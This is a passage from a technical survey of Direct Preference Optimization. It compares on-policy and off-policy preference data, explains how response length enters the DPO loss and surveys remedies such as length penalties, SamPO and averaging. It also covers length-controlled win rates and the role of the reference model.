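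Llama always gained more from its own (on-policy) responses. Phi-2 always did better with other models' (off-policy) responses, though its scores barely changed. Zephyr did much better with off-policy data in the first round, but after that round its own responses helped four times as much as more off-policy data. It scored 11 points lower when on-policy data came first and off-policy data second.

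Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so comparing its own attempts teaches it little about good ones. At that stage it needs varied data from other sources. Once it can write good responses, it gains more from high-quality comparisons of responses similar to those it already writes.

To separate these properties from who wrote the responses, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and they were off-policy for Zephyr. In the first round, the Llama pairs added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own responses (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback (12.7). After a round on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. So part of the pattern comes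 from the kind of data, as Sun and colleagues argue. But Zephyr's own responses added about four points more than Llama's in the second round, and UltraFeedback differs from the Llama pairs in more than variety.

The paper also offers a test for choosing between on-policy and off-policy responses. For each prompt, PairRM makes four comparisons, pitting each of two on-policy responses against each of two off-policy ones, and the developer trains on whichever source wins more often. Before training, on-policy responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper's caption defines the score the other way round, but only this reading fits the algorithm and the results.) The three models were each tested from three starting points, and the test picked the better source in eight of the nine cases. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when on-policy responses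 won 58% of comparisons but off-policy data helped more.

The test measures quality but not variety, so it fits the second stage of the explanation better than the first. It could also mislead a developer choosing between two off-policy datasets. The Llama pairs would have looked like the better choice for Zephyr's first round if judged by quality alone, but they were much worse.

### Mixing in a small share of on-policy data

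A developer can combine data from different sources. Pan and colleagues mixed 10% or 20% on-policy data into their UltraFeedback pairs for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using the model's own responses as the rejected ones. They did this with both high-quality preferred responses (mean reward −0.93) and lower-quality ones (−4.18).

| Preferred responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
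| High quality | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| High quality | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| High quality | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Lower quality | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Lower quality | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Lower quality | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

When the preferred responses were good, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by almost five points, and doubling that share raised it no further. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by about two points. When the preferred responses were of lower quality, the AlpacaEval 2 gain was under two points. The gain may be even smaller, because the table row for 0% on-policy data with these responses has the mean reward of Pan and colleagues' medium tier but the scores of their low tier. Measured from the medium tier's score of 26.7, the gain is at most one point.

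In such a pair, the rejected response covers what the model currently writes and the preferred response covers something better, which would explain why on-policy data helped less when the preferred responses were poor. The result also looks surprising given the experiment by He and colleagues, where the same Tülu model did badly on pairs that always rejected its own responses in favour of other models'. The difference may be due to the share of such pairs. When they make up only 10% or 20% of the data, the model cannot lower the loss on most of the data just by abandoning its own style.

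### How repeated rounds improve coverage

Most coverage theory treats the data as fixed. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied how coverage changes when a model repeatedly trains on its own newest responses. They argue that each round brings the policy closer to the optimal one, so the next batch of responses covers the optimal policy better and makes the next round more informative.

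For policies that score responses by a list of features, let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the optimal ones after $k$ rounds. The analysis gives a bound of the form

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\approx\; \frac{c}{n}\, C(r_k)$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs in each round, $c$ collects quantities that stay constant (and ignores a slowly growing logarithm), and $C(r)$ measures how poorly a policy at distance $r$ covers the optimal one. In the worst case $C(r)$ is $e^{2r}$. Starting at a distance of 3, with $c/n$ at 0.01, this worst case gives:

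| Round | Distance before | Coverage factor $C$ | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

If the developer instead collects all four batches from the starting policy, the coverage factor stays at 403 and the bound on the distance is 1.0. Lowering the bound to 0.12 that way would take about 265 batches. In general, Kim and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs a number of pairs proportional to $C/\epsilon^2$ to get within a distance $\epsilon$ of the optimum. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C \log(R/\epsilon)$, where $R$ limits the starting distance, so the large coverage factor is multiplied by a logarithm instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

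This works only if each round has enough pairs. If each round in the example had less than about 45% as many pairs, the bound would not shrink even in the first round. Kim and colleagues suggest using more data at the start, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the aim is precision.

The offline result assumes that the fixed data come from the starting policy. If the responses come from another model, that model's coverage of the optimum matters instead. This may explain Zephyr's results in Sun and colleagues' experiment. UltraFeedback's responses probably covered good answers better than Zephyr's own at first, but less well after one round.

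The theory also assumes that the model can express the optimal policy, an assumption that fails in Gopalan and colleagues' example. More rounds change which response pairs are in the data, but they do not remove that problem.

Kim and colleagues' experiments agree with the predicted direction. On Reddit summaries, they trained one Pythia 1.4B model for five on-policy rounds and another for five passes over the data from the first round. The on-policy model improved far more, while the other levelled off early and started to decline after the first pass. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval score rose from 32.0 to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3 after three off-policy passes. The off-policy model scored slightly higher on some other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5).

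They also designed a sampler that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to vary every feature. In theory, DPO with this sampler needs only two rounds and no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. Computing the fixed distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt. The published experiments do not include this sampler.

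### Cost and instability

On-policy training takes more work because the model has to write new responses, and a person or another model has to label them, before each round. HyPO avoids the labelling but still generates text at every step. Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on a reward model or another language model as the judge. Kim and colleagues point out that the policy converges to that judge's preferences, including its mistakes, and that repeated training on one judge's feedback can lead to overfitting.

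Training a model on its own responses can also make it worse. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, one on-policy round lowered Phi-2's score from 5.8 to 4.2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 5.4 to 4.9. When they replaced the DPO loss with a related one, SLiC-HF, an on-policy round after an off-policy one lowered Llama's score from 28.9 to 12.7. DPO on the same sequence of data sources had raised it to 40.6, so on-policy sampling alone does not explain the drop.

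On-policy training can stop helping after a few rounds. Kim and colleagues ran five on-policy rounds of REBEL, which trains the model to match differences in reward and measures each round's changes from the previous round's model. The model's AlpacaEval score peaked at 43.8 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Each round applies the same reward again on top of the last, so in theory the policy eventually produces only the highest-scoring response. When the researchers subtracted the reward that the model had already learned, the score kept rising, to 44.1.

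Pan and colleagues stopped at 20% on-policy data because earlier work had found that relying on it too heavily can destabilise training and sharply reduce performance. They did not test larger shares, so their results do not show at what share on-policy data would start to do harm.

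## How response length enters the loss

Models often write longer answers after DPO training than before. This can come partly from the data, since the policy can learn to write longer responses if the preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones. The loss can add to the problem because DPO sums the log-ratios of individual tokens, so a response with more tokens can move the margin further. Better preference pairs address the data problem, but most published remedies change the loss.

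### Longer preferred responses

Preferred responses are usually a little longer than rejected ones, though not in every dataset. The table gives average lengths in tokens. The first two rows come from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), and the last two from *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

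| Preference pairs | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | 79.6 | 75.7 | +5% |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | +8% |
| UltraFeedback | 269.1 | 235.4 | +14% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses | 357.0 | 365.8 | −2% |

Park and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on each of the first two datasets and sampled 256 answers from every trained model. On average, the answers were about twice as long as the responses in the data. Models trained with a smaller beta wrote longer answers.

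The formula for the DPO optimum shows how a difference of a few per cent can grow this much. If the lengths of the Reddit summaries were normally distributed and independent within each pair, the longer summary would win about 56% of comparisons. If the summaries differed only in length, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the longer one by about nine. Real summaries also differ in quality, so this estimate is rough. The policy can also go beyond the lengths in its data, as a policy did with headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

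DPO need not lengthen a model's output if the preferred responses are not longer than the rejected ones. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, and its answers became about 3% shorter. The starting model also matters. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, trained the same Llama model on UltraFeedback, where the preferred responses are longer. Its average length went from 421 tokens to 422. On the same data, Tulu2-13B-SFT, an older model from the Allen Institute, went from 262 tokens to 372. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama's extensive earlier training kept its length stable.

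### What the sum over tokens does

Let $d_t$ be the log-ratio of a single token. For a preferred response of $T_w$ tokens and a rejected response of $T_l$ tokens, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} d_t(y_w) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} d_t(y_l)$$

A loss that compares summed log-probabilities penalises long responses if it has no reference model, because every extra token makes a response less probable. If every token has a probability of 0.3, a response of 400 tokens has a log-probability of −482 nats and one of 100 tokens has −120. A preferred response of 400 tokens would then start about 361 nats behind a rejected response of 100. Meng and colleagues argue that training has to inflate the probabilities of long responses to overcome such a deficit.

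DPO has no such deficit at the start of training, because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which falls with length in the same way. When the policy and the reference model are identical, every $d_t$ is zero, so the sum is zero for a response of any length.

Length matters once training has changed the policy. Suppose the tokens of a 400-token preferred response have gained 0.02 nats each, and those of a 100-token rejected response have gained 0.05 nats each. The summed log-ratios are +8 and +5, so the margin is +3. The average log-ratios are +0.02 and +0.05, so dividing by length reverses the order and makes the margin −0.03 per token.

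Both answers are correct. The sum measures the change in the whole response. The preferred response has become about 3,000 times more likely than before, while the rejected one has become 148 times more likely. The average measures the change in a typical token, which is larger for the rejected response.

Summing over tokens also lets the model reduce the loss without learning anything about quality. If the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 nats gives a margin of 4 − 1 = +3. If the lengths are swapped, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01 nats gives −1 − (−4) = +3. The second shortcut is a form of likelihood displacement because it makes the preferred response less likely.

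Lu and colleagues tested how much this matters by drawing two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each subset and on the full dataset, using DPO and their own method, SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 49.7.

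| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the preferred responses were always shorter, DPO reduced the model's IFEval score from 37.2 to 6.0, while SamPO reduced it only to 33.9. Both methods used the same pairs, so the data alone cannot explain the collapse under DPO. Lowering the probability of most tokens could have caused it, though Lu and colleagues did not test that explanation. SamPO prevented the collapse but did not improve the model beyond its starting level.

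Lu and colleagues also argue that pairs with a longer preferred response contribute more to training and so make the model verbose. This is only partly right. Such a pair raises the probability of more tokens, but its margin also grows faster, which reduces the pair's weight in the gradient.

The sum also probably cannot create a preference for length by itself, though it can magnify a length bias in the data. At the start of training every pair has a weight of one half, so reversing a label exactly reverses the update. If the longer response wins as often as it loses, with similar length differences in both cases, the updates towards and away from greater length cancel. Later in training the weights differ between pairs, so the updates may not cancel.

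### Why longer answers score higher implicit rewards

To find out why responses grew longer, Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on responses in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on responses the trained policy wrote. They conclude that the policy exploits a flaw in its implicit reward that appears only outside the training data.

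However, some of this correlation is automatic. The log-ratio of a response sampled from the policy is, on average, a sum of per-token KL divergences, which are never negative. If the policy differs from the reference model by an average of 0.05 nats per token, its 100-token answers have an average log-ratio of about 5 and its 400-token answers about 20, even if the policy has no preference for length. This argument does not apply to the dataset's responses, which came from other sources. The same correlation appeared in models that Park and colleagues had trained with a length penalty, whose answers were much closer to normal length. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the implicit reward caused the lengthening.

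### A penalty for length

Park and colleagues' remedy starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts $\alpha$ for every token in the response, which they write as $\alpha|y|$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The derivation then runs as it does for ordinary DPO, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of the reward. If $\rho^*(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response under the optimal policy, solving for the original reward gives

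$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta\,\big[\rho^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The labels still reflect the original reward, so this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry model. The sum $Z(x)$ cancels as before, and the loss gains one term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta \times \text{margin} + \alpha(T_w - T_l)\big)$$

The length term penalises longer responses despite its plus sign. It attributes part of each preference to length, so the policy has less to learn from a pair whose preferred response is longer. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a pair's initial weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty lowers the optimal margin by 0.1 nats for every extra token in the preferred response.

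With this loss, average length rose only slightly above that of the SFT model. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the datasets. Adding the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit of the penalty was clearer between models whose answers were about equally long. Penalised models trained with a small beta wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalised models trained with a beta of 0.5, but their win rates were almost 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The penalised models had also moved further from the reference model, so moving far from it does not necessarily make answers much longer.

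The length penalty also changed the course of training. With ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.1, answers to the dialogue prompts nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass over the data). The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With the penalty, the win rate improved steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and little more than half the length. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to produce longer answers, which GPT-4 rates higher, and then fails to learn subtler differences.

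The penalty depends only on the difference in length, so a proof that needs 300 more tokens than a wrong answer has the same $\alpha(T_w - T_l)$ as 300 tokens of padding. The developer also has to choose $\alpha$. Park and colleagues used different values for their two datasets and tested only one size of model.

### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, keeps the sum but gives both responses the same number of terms. Let $T_m$ be the length of the shorter response. At each step, the method draws $T_m$ tokens at random from each response and sums only their log-ratios:

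$$\text{margin}_{\text{SamPO}} = \sum_{t \in S_w} d_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \in S_l} d_t(y_l), \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$$

In the example with 400 and 100 tokens, SamPO samples 100 tokens from the preferred response, which add up to about +2, and keeps all 100 from the rejected one, which add up to +5, so the margin is about −3. On average, SamPO's margin equals the difference between the two per-token averages multiplied by the shorter length. It therefore puts the two responses in the same order as their per-token averages would, but its scale is closer to that of ordinary DPO.

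Lu and colleagues compared SamPO with other methods on UltraFeedback. The table shows average output length in tokens and the raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Tulu 2 13B: length | Raw | LC | Llama 3 8B: length | Raw | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 421 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 372 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 422 | 23.3 | 23.2 |
| Length penalty | 250 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 377 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
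| SimPO | 336 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 375 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| SamPO | 339 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 375 | 29.0 | 32.0 |

SamPO had the highest scores with both models. With Tulu, the length penalty produced the shortest answers but had a lower length-controlled score than DPO, so it must have reduced quality somewhat as well as length. With Llama, the penalty helped. Lu and colleagues kept almost all settings the same across methods, which may have put SimPO at a disadvantage.

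SamPO can produce shorter or longer answers than DPO, depending on the task. A Pythia model trained with SamPO averaged 113 tokens on Anthropic's dialogues, compared with 250 for DPO, but 70 tokens on Reddit summaries, compared with 54 for DPO. SamPO had the higher win rate on both tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge. Human judges found 78.2% of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers acceptable after SamPO, 72.0% after DPO and 70.0% before either, with the largest gain in logical reasoning.

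Length-desensitised DPO, another proposal from 2024, reduces the influence of the extra tokens instead of sampling. It counts the first $T_m$ tokens of each response in full and multiplies the log-probabilities of any later tokens by a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$\log\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le T_m} \log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \kappa \sum_{t > T_m} \log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Setting $\kappa$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one. If the reference model's log-probabilities are weighted the same way, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 gives the preferred response in the example a log-ratio of 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, which equals the rejected response's log-ratio, so the margin is zero. The method weights tokens by position, so a long answer that ends with its conclusion loses part of the training signal for that conclusion. SamPO doesn't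 depend on position because it gives every token the same chance of selection.

### Averaging over tokens

The simplest change is to divide each response's log-ratio by its length. This is length-normalised DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} d_t(y_w) - \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t=1}^{T_l} d_t(y_l)\right]\right)$$

SimPO also averages, but over log-probabilities instead of log-ratios, because it has no reference model:

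$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The preferred response's lead should exceed the target $\gamma$. Averaging matters more here than in DPO because without it SimPO would have the 361-nat deficit described above. Meng and colleagues report that removing the division by length made the model write longer and worse responses. They also prefer the average because it is close to the quantity that guides generation.

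These losses give different results for the example pair. The weight in the last column shows how strongly each loss would keep pushing the two responses apart, compared with 0.50 at the start of DPO training.

| Loss | Settings | Value inside the sigmoid | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Length penalty | β = 0.1, α = 0.01 | 3.30 | 0.04 |
| Length-desensitised DPO | β = 0.1, κ = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
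| SamPO | β = 0.1 | about −0.30 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalised DPO | β = 5 | −0.15 | 0.54 |

The length penalty almost removes this pair from training because its preferred response is so much longer than the rejected one. SamPO and averaging give the pair more weight than DPO does, because the preferred response scores lower per token than the rejected one. Both methods limit the influence of length by reducing how much each token of the long response contributes to the update. SamPO trains on only a quarter of those tokens at each step, and averaging divides each token's contribution by 400.

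Averaging can also make answers too short. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Anthropic's dialogues, a Pythia model trained with SimPO averaged 15 tokens per answer. It answered "Sure!" where a preferred response in the data offered to send links. GPT-4 still preferred its answers to those of the SFT model 79% of the time. On Reddit summaries, SimPO's output averaged 32 tokens, was sometimes ungrammatical, and won 33% of comparisons.

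### Why averaged losses need a larger beta

An average over hundreds of tokens is hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so beta has to be larger to have the same effect. If both responses have $T$ tokens, a length-normalised loss with beta $b$ is identical to ordinary DPO with beta $b/T$. A normalised beta of 5 corresponds to an ordinary beta of 0.1 for 50-token responses, 0.0125 for 400 tokens and 0.0005 for 10,000 tokens. No single conversion exists when the two responses differ in length.

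Published settings reflect this. Geng and colleagues used betas of 5 and 10 with averaged log-ratios, and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 recipe used 5. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. A reader who mistook these for ordinary betas would wrongly conclude that the developers had kept their models very close to the reference model.

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent use of length-normalised DPO to train Violetto, a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters. The short DPO stage came between distillation from a larger model and reinforcement learning. It used a beta of 5 and about 18,000 mathematics pairs from the Olmo 3 data, in which the preferred solution came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. The team averaged log-probabilities over each response's tokens so that the training signal would not favour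 longer or shorter responses.

The benchmark results suggest that the solutions became longer anyway. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, scores on all seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 4 to 9 points after DPO. With a limit of 64,000, three rose and four fell. The larger limit added at most 2.5 points on any benchmark before DPO, but between 5.6 and 13.8 points afterwards. The most likely explanation is that many more solutions were cut off at 64,000 tokens after DPO. This is an inference, because Prignano and colleagues do not report average lengths and the two sets of tests also differed in how many requests ran at once. They also did not train a version with the ordinary sum, so it is unknown whether that would have produced even longer solutions.

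Normalising the loss for length does not remove length differences from the data. If the stronger model's solutions are longer because they include more thorough checks, the policy can still learn to write longer solutions with more thorough checks.

### The case against averaging

Huang and colleagues provide the strongest experimental evidence against averaging. They studied a variant of DPO that gives more weight to tokens that the reference model attends to when it judges the two responses. The weights add up to the length of the response, so the loss still depends on length, as it does in DPO. In one test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they removed the length factor, turning the weighted sum into a weighted average.

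| Loss | AlpacaEval LC | AlpacaEval raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| Weighted sum | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |
| Weighted average | 62.0 | 55.7 | 6.79 | 44.6 |

The model trained with the average token log-probability scored 7.5 points lower on Arena-Hard and 0.4 lower on MT-Bench than the model trained with the sum. A badly chosen beta probably does not explain this. Huang and colleagues raised beta from 0.005 to 2.0 for the average, and this 400-fold increase roughly offsets dividing by the response length, which averaged about 360 tokens in their data.

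However, averaging did slightly better on length-controlled AlpacaEval, the only one of the four scores that corrects for length. If averaging made the answers shorter, judges who prefer long answers would have lowered the other three scores even if quality had stayed the same. Huang and colleagues do not report the lengths for this comparison. The result also comes from attention-weighted DPO on one model, so ordinary length-normalised DPO may behave differently. In the same paper, SimPO, which also averages, scored slightly higher than DPO on Arena-Hard (54.9) and lower on MT-Bench (6.51).

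Huang and colleagues suspect that the average hurts because it no longer matches the objective from which DPO derives. We can see the mismatch by working out the optimum. With unlimited data that fits the Bradley–Terry model, the normalised implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio divided by $|y|$, must equal the true reward minus some amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

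$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y) - c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $c(x)$ takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. Length now multiplies the reward. Suppose two responses are equally good, both with rewards 0.05 above $c(x)$, and beta is 5. The optimum raises the log-probability of a 400-token response by 4 nats and that of a 100-token response by 1 nat, so the longer one becomes 20 times more likely relative to the shorter one. If both rewards are 0.05 below $c(x)$, the longer response loses more. Under ordinary DPO, two equally good responses always gain or lose by the same amount.

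Averaging stops a long response from getting a large margin out of many tiny changes, but at the optimum it also moves the probabilities of long responses further. This might have contributed to Violetto's longer solutions if most of the long ones were good. Short training runs stay far from the optimum, so the effect may be small in practice.

Another theoretical criticism concerns the length penalty instead of the average. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, generalise the theory of human choice behind DPO and ask which variants fit it. To justify corrections for length, they look for the one probability that best summarises the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. If they measure closeness with the KL divergence, the answer is the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the average log-probability that SimPO uses. With another measure, the Itakura–Saito divergence,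 it is the harmonic mean, which they write in the form of Park and colleagues' penalty:

$$\log\tilde\pi(y \mid x) = \log\pi(y \mid x) + \alpha_y |y|$$

Here $\alpha_y$ varies between responses and depends slightly on length, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a possible bias. If every token has a probability of 0.3, $\alpha_y$ is 1.192 for 100 tokens and 1.201 for 400. They propose replacing $|y|$ with $|y| - 1$, which removes the dependence in this case. In Park and colleagues' loss, $\alpha$ is the same for both responses, so the $-1$ terms cancel when one length is subtracted from the other, and the correction has no effect. The theory is compatible with both averaging and the penalty, but it does not predict which trains better models.

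### Raw and length-controlled win rates

These methods are hard to evaluate because the judges also have a length bias, so a method that only lengthens answers can look like an improvement. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which GPT-4 judged several 13-billion-parameter models against an older OpenAI model. The correlation between a model's win rate and the average number of distinct tokens in its answers was 0.96.

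Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi\gamma_x\big)$$

The term $\theta$ is the model's general advantage, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between its answer and the opponent's, and $s$ is the typical size of that difference. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so the length term is bounded. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero, predicts the chance of winning on each instruction and averages the results.

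Suppose a model is exactly as good as its opponent but always writes longer answers, and the extra length adds 1 to the value inside the sigmoid. Its raw win rate is 73%, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

Controlling for length can change a ranking. Lu and colleagues also trained Tulu 2 with a version of DPO that updates the reference model during training. Compared with ordinary DPO, the average answer grew from 372 to 400 tokens and the raw win rate rose from 10.7% to 12.2%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 15.0% to 14.2%. In the leaderboard scores that Meng and colleagues list, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO has a raw win rate of 37.9%, compared with 29.1% for Anthropic's much larger Claude 3 Opus. Claude's answers were about a quarter shorter, and with length control the two models are almost equal, at 40.3% for Llama and 40.5% for Claude.

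Length control is less reliable when a model's answers are nearly always much longer than its opponent's, because the data then contain few comparisons at equal length and the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the regression curve. Some tasks also need long answers, and the regression cannot separate useful detail from padding. It also does not correct for headings, bullet points or other formatting that judges may like.

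## Choice of the reference model

Every margin in the DPO loss is a change from the reference model, so the choice of that model decides where training starts counting. For each preference pair the reference model contributes a single number, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If we call this difference a model's lead and write it as $\Delta$, the margin is the policy's lead minus the reference model's lead:

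$$\text{margin} = \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \Delta = \log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 30 nats higher than the chosen one. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so it has the same 30-nat gap and the margin is zero. When the margin reaches 20 nats, the loss at a beta of 0.1 has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127, but the policy still gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 nats higher. The margin must exceed 30 nats before the policy ranks the pair correctly, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.50 to 0.05.

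Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) formalise this as a theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability $c$ nats higher than the chosen one, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on it is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. This threshold is 0.049 for the pair above, but 0.693 for a pair on which the reference model is neutral. The average loss is therefore a poor measure of how many pairs the policy ranks correctly.

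Perfect training would not always close the gap either. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 30 nats and 73% of people prefer the other response, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 shifts the difference by only about 10 nats, which leaves the rejected response 20 nats ahead. More than 95% of people would have to agree for the optimal policy to favour the better response. This is intended in RLHF, since the KL penalty exists to preserve some of what the reference model already favours.

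### How often the reward and the policy are right

The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly when the margin is positive, and the policy does so when its own lead is positive. Liu and colleagues measured how often each ranked held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, using an SFT version of Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 7B, a fine-tune of Llama 2.

| Beta | Mistral: reward | Mistral: policy | Tülu 2: reward | Tülu 2: policy |
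|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

At a beta of 0.1, the implicit reward ranks 72% and 77% of pairs correctly for the two policies, but the policies themselves do no better than chance. Training software usually reports the implicit reward's figure as "accuracy", and a developer could easily mistake it for the policy's. A smaller beta helps the policy because each pair's weight falls more slowly. At a beta of 0.01, a pair that has gained 30 nats still has a weight of 0.43.

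Chen, Malladi and colleagues found the same weakness in published models. Most of those they tested, including Llama 2 Chat and the DPO version of Zephyr, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. They also trained three models on Anthropic's dialogues. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs Pythia 2.8B had ranked wrongly at the start. Most of the improvement in the loss came from pairs the model already ranked correctly.

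It is less clear how much this matters. A long response has a low total probability however good it is, so some of these "errors" only reflect length. On one dataset, four published models ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 53–54% by average log-probability per token. Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their own experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. In Liu and colleagues' table, too, the policies ranked pairs most accurately at a beta of 0.005, where their benchmark scores were already past their peak.

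### When the policy and the reference model start apart

If the policy and the reference model differ when training begins, pairs do not all start with a weight of 0.50, even though the policy has not yet learned anything from them. With a beta of 0.1, a pair with a starting margin of 20 has a weight of 0.12, so it has less effect on training. A pair with a starting margin of −20 has a weight of 0.88.

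A low starting weight is sometimes appropriate. When a developer resumes DPO from a half-trained policy and keeps the original SFT model as the reference, they want to give less weight to pairs the policy has already learned. But if the reference is an unrelated model, the 20 nats may come only from an odd phrase to which the two models assign different probabilities.

This kind of mismatch is easy to detect. When the policy and the reference model are identical and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network) is disabled, the loss on the first batch is 0.693. Any other value means they differ, whether or not the developer intended it.

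### The SFT model, or a copy tuned on the preferred responses

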